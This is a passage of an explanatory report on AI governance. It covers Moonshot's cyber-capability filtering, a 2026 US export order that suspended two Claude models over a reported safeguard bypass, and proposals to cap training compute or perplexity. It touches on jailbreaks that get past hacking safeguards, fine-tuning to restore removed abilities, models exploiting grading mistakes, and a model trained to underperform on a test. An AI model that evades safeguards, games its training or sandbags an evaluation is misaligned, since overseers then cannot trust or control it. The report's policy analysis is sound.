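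Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. On an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. The precautions roughly doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeded about four times in five. It also did better than K3, so Moonshot was still releasing a model that was better at hacking than the one it had published in July.

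One reason may be that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more compute spent on later training. The filter presumably applied only to that later stage, so it left in place any hacking knowledge K3 already had. Hacking also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which improved a great deal in K3.1 Pro. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

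Anyone with the weights can try to restore the knowledge Moonshot left out. Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on 100 million tokens takes about 44 H100-hours at 40% utilization, although holding the model in memory requires many chips. Restoring the missing ability might take much more training, but it would still cost a tiny fraction of what Moonshot spent. Leaving knowledge out of a model is still likely to be more durable than training it to refuse, because anyone who wants the ability has to find good data and train the model on it.

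Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of all this unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the numbers before the weights came out. Moonshot promised the weights for November 4, again eleven days after the hosted launch, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5.

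Moonshot tested for a dangerous ability, acted on the danger before publishing and disclosed the result, which is much of what a release gate requires. It acted voluntarily and judged its own work, but no American law or chip rule had produced anything similar from a Chinese developer. Its reasons aren't clear. China's draft controls had come out only a week earlier, too late to have caused a decision about training data, though Moonshot may have known they were coming. The American threats in July, or the publicity about K3's hacking scores, could also have influenced the company.

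Moonshot's rule is much looser than a fixed limit because it compares a new open model with the best closed ones. An open model can be very good at hacking and still not extend the "absolute frontier". As closed models improve, the rule permits Moonshot to publish the weights of models that are increasingly good at hacking.

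## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

Moonshot decided for itself what K3.1 Pro should be unable to do. The US government has twice tried to control finished models, using the export regulations that also cover chips. In January 2025 it wrote a general rule on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it sent an order to one company, Anthropic, and two Claude models went offline worldwide.

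### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule was mostly about chips, but it also created a category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. California and New York later used the same figure. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that sending such weights to any other country would have required a license. BIS would have refused one by default unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany. Companies from those places would have been exempt if they stored the weights securely. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer produced abroad in a data center with controlled American chips.

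Published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute had gone into them, and closed weights were exempt if they were less powerful than the best open model. Hogan Lovells links the first exemption to BIS's general policy of not controlling published software and technology. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication. An export license requirement would not stop people abroad from downloading them. Restricting a weaker closed model would also achieve little when a stronger one is free.

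This reasoning applies only after a model is published. BIS could in principle have required a license before the first upload, although that would raise free-speech problems. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations' exception for widely distributed software reflects First Amendment values. The rule let a developer that used more than 10²⁶ training operations avoid the control by publishing its model for anyone to download. That makes some sense if the aim is to keep American companies' secrets from rivals, but not if it is to keep dangerous models from the public.

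BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It called this a rescission in its press release, but the text stayed in the regulations. BIS did not formally rescind the control on weights until November 2026. Even if BIS had enforced the control, it would not have applied to the events of June 2026, because Anthropic was not sending its weights to anyone.

### From the order to the return of access

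Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after the president's executive order on voluntary testing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

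At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the information came from Amazon researchers and that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models.

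The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denies that the Amazon report showed any ability unique to Mythos 5, saying that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the findings. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so Amazon and the government could check its claim.

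Access came back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before broad release.

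The order's influence went beyond Anthropic. Also on June 26, a second developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) identifies the release as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The June 2 executive order had made cooperation voluntary, but as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". For a few weeks, the United States had something close to an approval requirement for releases by two leading closed-model developers, but no public standard for approval.

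### Is hosted access an export?

Lawyers questioned whether the Commerce Department had any authority over access to a hosted model, because the model stays on the provider's servers. Export law developed around things that move, such as goods, software and technical documents.

Commerce cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company by letter that it needs a license because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreigner.

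The larger difficulty is the word "release". The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also advised since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the agency lacked it.

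The Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to reply that distillation makes access a slow form of release, because a rival could train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers. The essay compares this to sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The regulations do not treat that as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. The analogy is good as law but fits the facts less well, since Anthropic itself says that Chinese companies have collected tens of millions of its models' answers. Even so, distillation is a reason to stop bulk collection, and it hardly justifies cutting off a single engineer in Toronto.

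Under another theory, a model's individual answers are the export. Just Security argues that a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked document. This theory would give officials a basis for controlling particular outputs, but Lutnick's letter named two whole models without identifying any outputs.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with less reason to decide whether providing a computing service counts as an export. The chip rule of November 2026 mostly avoids that question. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule controls the use of the chips in a data center, so BIS doesn't have to call the computing service an export.

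### What the order could do that a compute rule cannot

Commerce acted on evidence about a particular model that a measure of training compute could not have provided. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so pre-training compute can't be used to distinguish them. They differed in their safeguards and customers, and officials used both when they restored access, first to vetted partners and then to the public behind a new classifier. A compute threshold would have treated Fable 5 the same way when it was released, when the order was issued and when access was restored.

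But the evidence arrived only after Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic could still switch it off the same evening because it was a closed model. If it had been an open-weight model, copies would already have been on machines all over the world.

Earlier testing might not have helped. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others took part in thousands of hours of testing of Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The company argues that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases. Reddie agrees that safeguards can't be perfect. A workable pre-release check therefore needs a rule for how serious a flaw must be to block a model.

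Anthropic has proposed a system for scoring jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others helping to draft it. The criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion resembles both the 2025 exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one and Moonshot's promise not to extend the "absolute frontier". All three measure danger against what people can already get. This is a sensible way to judge the extra harm from one more model, but it means every strong open release also loosens the standard for closed models.

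Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, under a license that lets anyone use and modify it. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai didn't train the model overnight, so at most it chose the release date and the marketing in response to the order. The marketing promised access that no border could interrupt. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, but Commerce had no way to recall it, even if someone found a dangerous ability in it.

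The order applied to a developer that could monitor its users and was willing to obey. It may also have sent some of those users elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from it not to depend on American AI. They cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That rise began long before June, so the order can't explain most of it. A better sign of the order's effect is that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If enough customers move to open models in response to such offers, a control on closed models leaves fewer people using systems that a provider can monitor or withdraw.

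*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the quick reversal proves the government could not sustain the restriction while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but Commerce also obtained a new safeguard and a promise of earlier access to future models, so it may have reversed the order because it got what it wanted.

### Where export law can still act on open models

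Khawam starts from the June order and asks what export controls can do about open-weight models. In Khawam's account, developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so a license requirement can no longer restrict access. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints, where someone still controls something that others need.

Existing rules offer a few options. Before training, a government can restrict chips and rented computing power. Until the weights are published, the developer can keep them secret, and giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. But BIS has withdrawn the one rule written for that situation. A government can also try to stop foreign developers from training open models on a closed model's answers. The June order did this for 19 days as a side effect,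 but its legal authority is contested.

People still need chips to run a large model after it is published. If they use Nvidia's B200s, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2.3 million, less than a fifth of what a foreign data center may provide to Chinese companies without a license. This limit therefore doesn't stop Chinese companies from running even one of the largest open models, and smaller models need far less computing power.

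Uren reports that Washington has also considered sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers. None of these measures is much use against an American company that publishes its own model, because it can buy chips at home and the 2025 rule would have exempted its weights once they were public. The voluntary federal review that followed the June order also leaves out open-weight models from American companies, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

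## Proposals to cap training itself

Legal thresholds attach duties to large training runs, and chip controls make such runs harder for some countries, but some researchers want governments to ban the largest runs. If a worldwide ban held, a developer who refuses to submit models for testing couldn't train the largest ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted such a moratorium, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

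The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI proposed a looser limit, based on how well a model predicts text rather than on its training compute.

### What the draft agreement bans

MIRI's plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building it with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The treaty would stop progress toward it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join them.

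| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the one in California and New York. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with three times as much compute as the cap would allow, and Kimi K3 with perhaps ten times as much. Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models in August 2025, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

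A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to hand over its code, all its training data and a compute estimate. Inspectors at the site would check that the run used only methods from an approved list. A new international body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The proposed ban still involves testing. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, so they use compute as a proxy. The international body would test models from the middle band to see whether the limits should be lowered. It would also have to rely on testing to catch narrower dangers. For example, the 2023 US order set its threshold for biological models at 10²³ FLOP, and the draft would allow a run of that size if the inspectors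 approved.

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models they have already downloaded. The draft's limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements.

### Finding the chips

To enforce a cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

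Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest, which seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which are the chips least likely to appear in sales records.

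New chips are less of a problem because inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared site, and factories that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making them. Members' chip purchases would have a presumption of approval and non-members' a presumption of denial, which would give countries a reason to join.

### Why a cap needs limits on research and distillation

A fixed cap would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty is signed. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, anyone could train a model with that ability in the unmonitored band after 4.2 years, or after two years if it falls tenfold a year.

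Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention during the halt might give inspectors little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that a cap on compute would be nearly useless.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on spreading training over many small sites, since these would weaken the monitoring too. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

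To enforce such a proposal, governments would interview researchers, track their jobs, place auditors in some organizations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it.

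Chip monitoring wouldn't do much to limit research, which can require few chips. The original transformer experiments, for example, ran on a single machine with eight. Scher and colleagues admit that a small secret project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

The draft says much less about distillation, and has no clause that names it. The nearest provisions are the limit on further training and the list of approved methods. These leave a gap. DeepSeek's R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes

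6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. Even a pass through 400 billion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, at about 9 × 10²² FLOP, stays just under the limit on further training, although it would need the inspectors' approval.

A ban on large training runs would prevent anyone from training stronger teacher models. But the draft lets companies go on running the models they already have, so small developers could spend years training their own models on the answers of the best model that existed when the treaty took effect. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count the teacher's compute or restrict the bulk collection of its answers.

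### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, who is also a lead author of the draft, lists 15 developments that could make such a regime impossible. Barnett rates four as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to allow inspections, and six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. Barnett rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress, because published methods can't be erased from public knowledge.

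As with any compute threshold, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, until a cluster too small to monitor was enough to train a dangerous model. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Kimi K3 may have taken around 10²⁵ FLOP to train, though that is a guess. If it did, a year-long run on such a cluster would be enough to match K3 by late 2027 with the compute needed falling tenfold each year, or by spring 2029 with it falling threefold. The same arithmetic applies to a model that is dangerous in Barnett's sense, which K3 is not.

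Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, do much of the work of building a model that could, or be modified to do either. Once a company has trained such a model, its government can't prove to rivals that the model is gone. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and no one yet knows how to verify that all of them have been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor the running of models as well as their training.

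This would mean monitoring much smaller clusters. The draft leaves clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, and these have 1.28 terabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fits comfortably, while Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, is slightly too big. Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very likely fit in that memory.

The permission to keep using existing models was also easier to defend in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues didn't think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The later a halt comes, the more likely some existing model also needs monitoring.

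Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody will recognize the point of no return in advance. This argument supports early action whatever the evidence, so its strength depends on how little burden the early steps impose. Most of Barnett's recommendations would impose a fairly small burden: finding existing chips, building location checks into new ones, renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. The reporting requirement is close to the testing half of a release gate.

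### How ready the verification tools are

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware and rated how close each is to use. Some work on a whole data center, and others would be built into the chip.

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Inspectors visit data centers and factories | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use and heat reveal large sites | Usable now, but only for rough detection |
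| Workload classification | Software recognizes training from power and network patterns | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Location checks | Trusted servers time a chip's replies to estimate its distance | Near term |
| Attestation | The chip signs a statement about the program it ran | Needs research |
| On-chip metering | A protected counter adds up the chip's operations | Needs research |
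| Proof of training | A verifier repeats parts of a logged run and compares the weights | Needs research |
| Licensed chips | The chip slows down or stops unless regulators renew its license | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Training starts only after several governments sign electronically | Speculative |

Most of the tools that work today monitor whole sites. In one study, workload classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who tries to disguise the training. Power readings can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

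The chip-level tools would provide much better evidence of whether parties are complying with a treaty, but they are less mature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. The H100 can also sign statements about its software. That feature doesn't yet cover the large groups of chips that companies use to train large models.

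Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If work started in early 2027, they would come into general use between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such designs until sometime between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little or no time to spare.

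A treaty signed sooner would have to rely on on-site inspection. The draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeat runs of declared work, and requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model does. That might work less well for large mixture-of-experts models, which send a lot of data between chips even when answering questions.

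These tools don't have to be perfect. Ansari compares the standard they should meet to that of nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that cheating leaves evidence. For companies, it's enough if getting around the hardware costs more than obeying the rule. But these tools count or restrict computation, and Ansari concludes that those tied only to training compute will eventually need to be supplemented with tests of what models can do.

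### Limiting prediction instead of compute

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30, 2026, that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, as reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

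Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text it has not seen. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would have to be a minimum that companies agreed not to go below until they had shown adequate safeguards.

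A perplexity limit is attractive because perplexity measures a result of training, whereas FLOP measures an input. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and was a weaker model, so a FLOP limit is stricter on Llama, while a perplexity limit would probably be stricter on V3. If better algorithms or a mixture-of-experts design let a developer reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity limit would still apply without yearly revision. Developers already track prediction error during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit, whereas a release test happens only after the model is finished.

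However, perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning took DeepSeek's R1-Zero from failing most problems in a math competition to solving most of them. It rewarded correct final answers and didn't train the model to predict ordinary text, so perplexity could easily have failed to reflect most of the gain. A company at its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable in this way. Models can also learn to exploit grading mistakes during reinforcement learning, so a limit that encouraged more of this training might make models harder to trust.

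A perplexity limit would also be easy to game. A company would want its model to look worse than it is, which is easier than making it look better, as cheating on an ordinary benchmark requires. It could, for instance, train the model to predict the test text badly without changing its other abilities. Keeping the test texts secret and giving auditors access to the model's full probabilities would help prevent this.

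Perplexity still looks better than FLOP for comparing pre-trained models made in different ways. But a limit on perplexity alone would miss much of the training that has recently improved models most. An agreement among companies also would not constrain a developer that stayed out of it and published its models' weights.

### Objections to a ban

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty's ban would forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models, that safe specialized systems could still improve, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. That reply is strong for someone who accepts the 10%. But stopping nearly all large training runs for decades is far out of proportion to a lesser danger, such as an open model that helps criminals break into company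 networks.

Critics also worry that power would be concentrated in a few countries. The treaty's executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Ansari adds that remote off-switches would give the few countries that produce advanced chips power over all the others. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Even if they are right, a country like India or Brazil would still have no vote on rules that bind its own companies.

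*Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier OpenAI post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. The draft partly confirms this, since it involves tracking researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers to limit abuse. But AI research is much more widespread than nuclear weapons research ever was, and much of it needs only a computer.

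Enforcement against countries outside the treaty is the most dangerous part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without stopping others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore allows members to use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. Its precedents include the 2025 Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. Using force against a nuclear-armed country would be far riskier. A determined state can also leave a treaty and accept the sanctions, as North Korea did. Barnett replies that leaders frightened enough to halt their own AI programs would probably be willing to enforce the halt abroad.

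Scher and colleagues say there is not yet enough political will to cap training. MIRI answers that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. It suggests starting with smaller steps, such as having the United States and China notify each other of major training runs.

The ban also loses the main attraction of chip controls, which was that they seemed to need nobody's consent. It requires China to agree, as a global release gate would, and to accept American inspectors in its data centers. Two governments with that much trust could presumably agree to test models before release instead, while giving up much less. MIRI's best answer is that testing a finished model may come too late, because if the model turns out to be catastrophically dangerous, neither government can prove to the other that it has deleted every copy.
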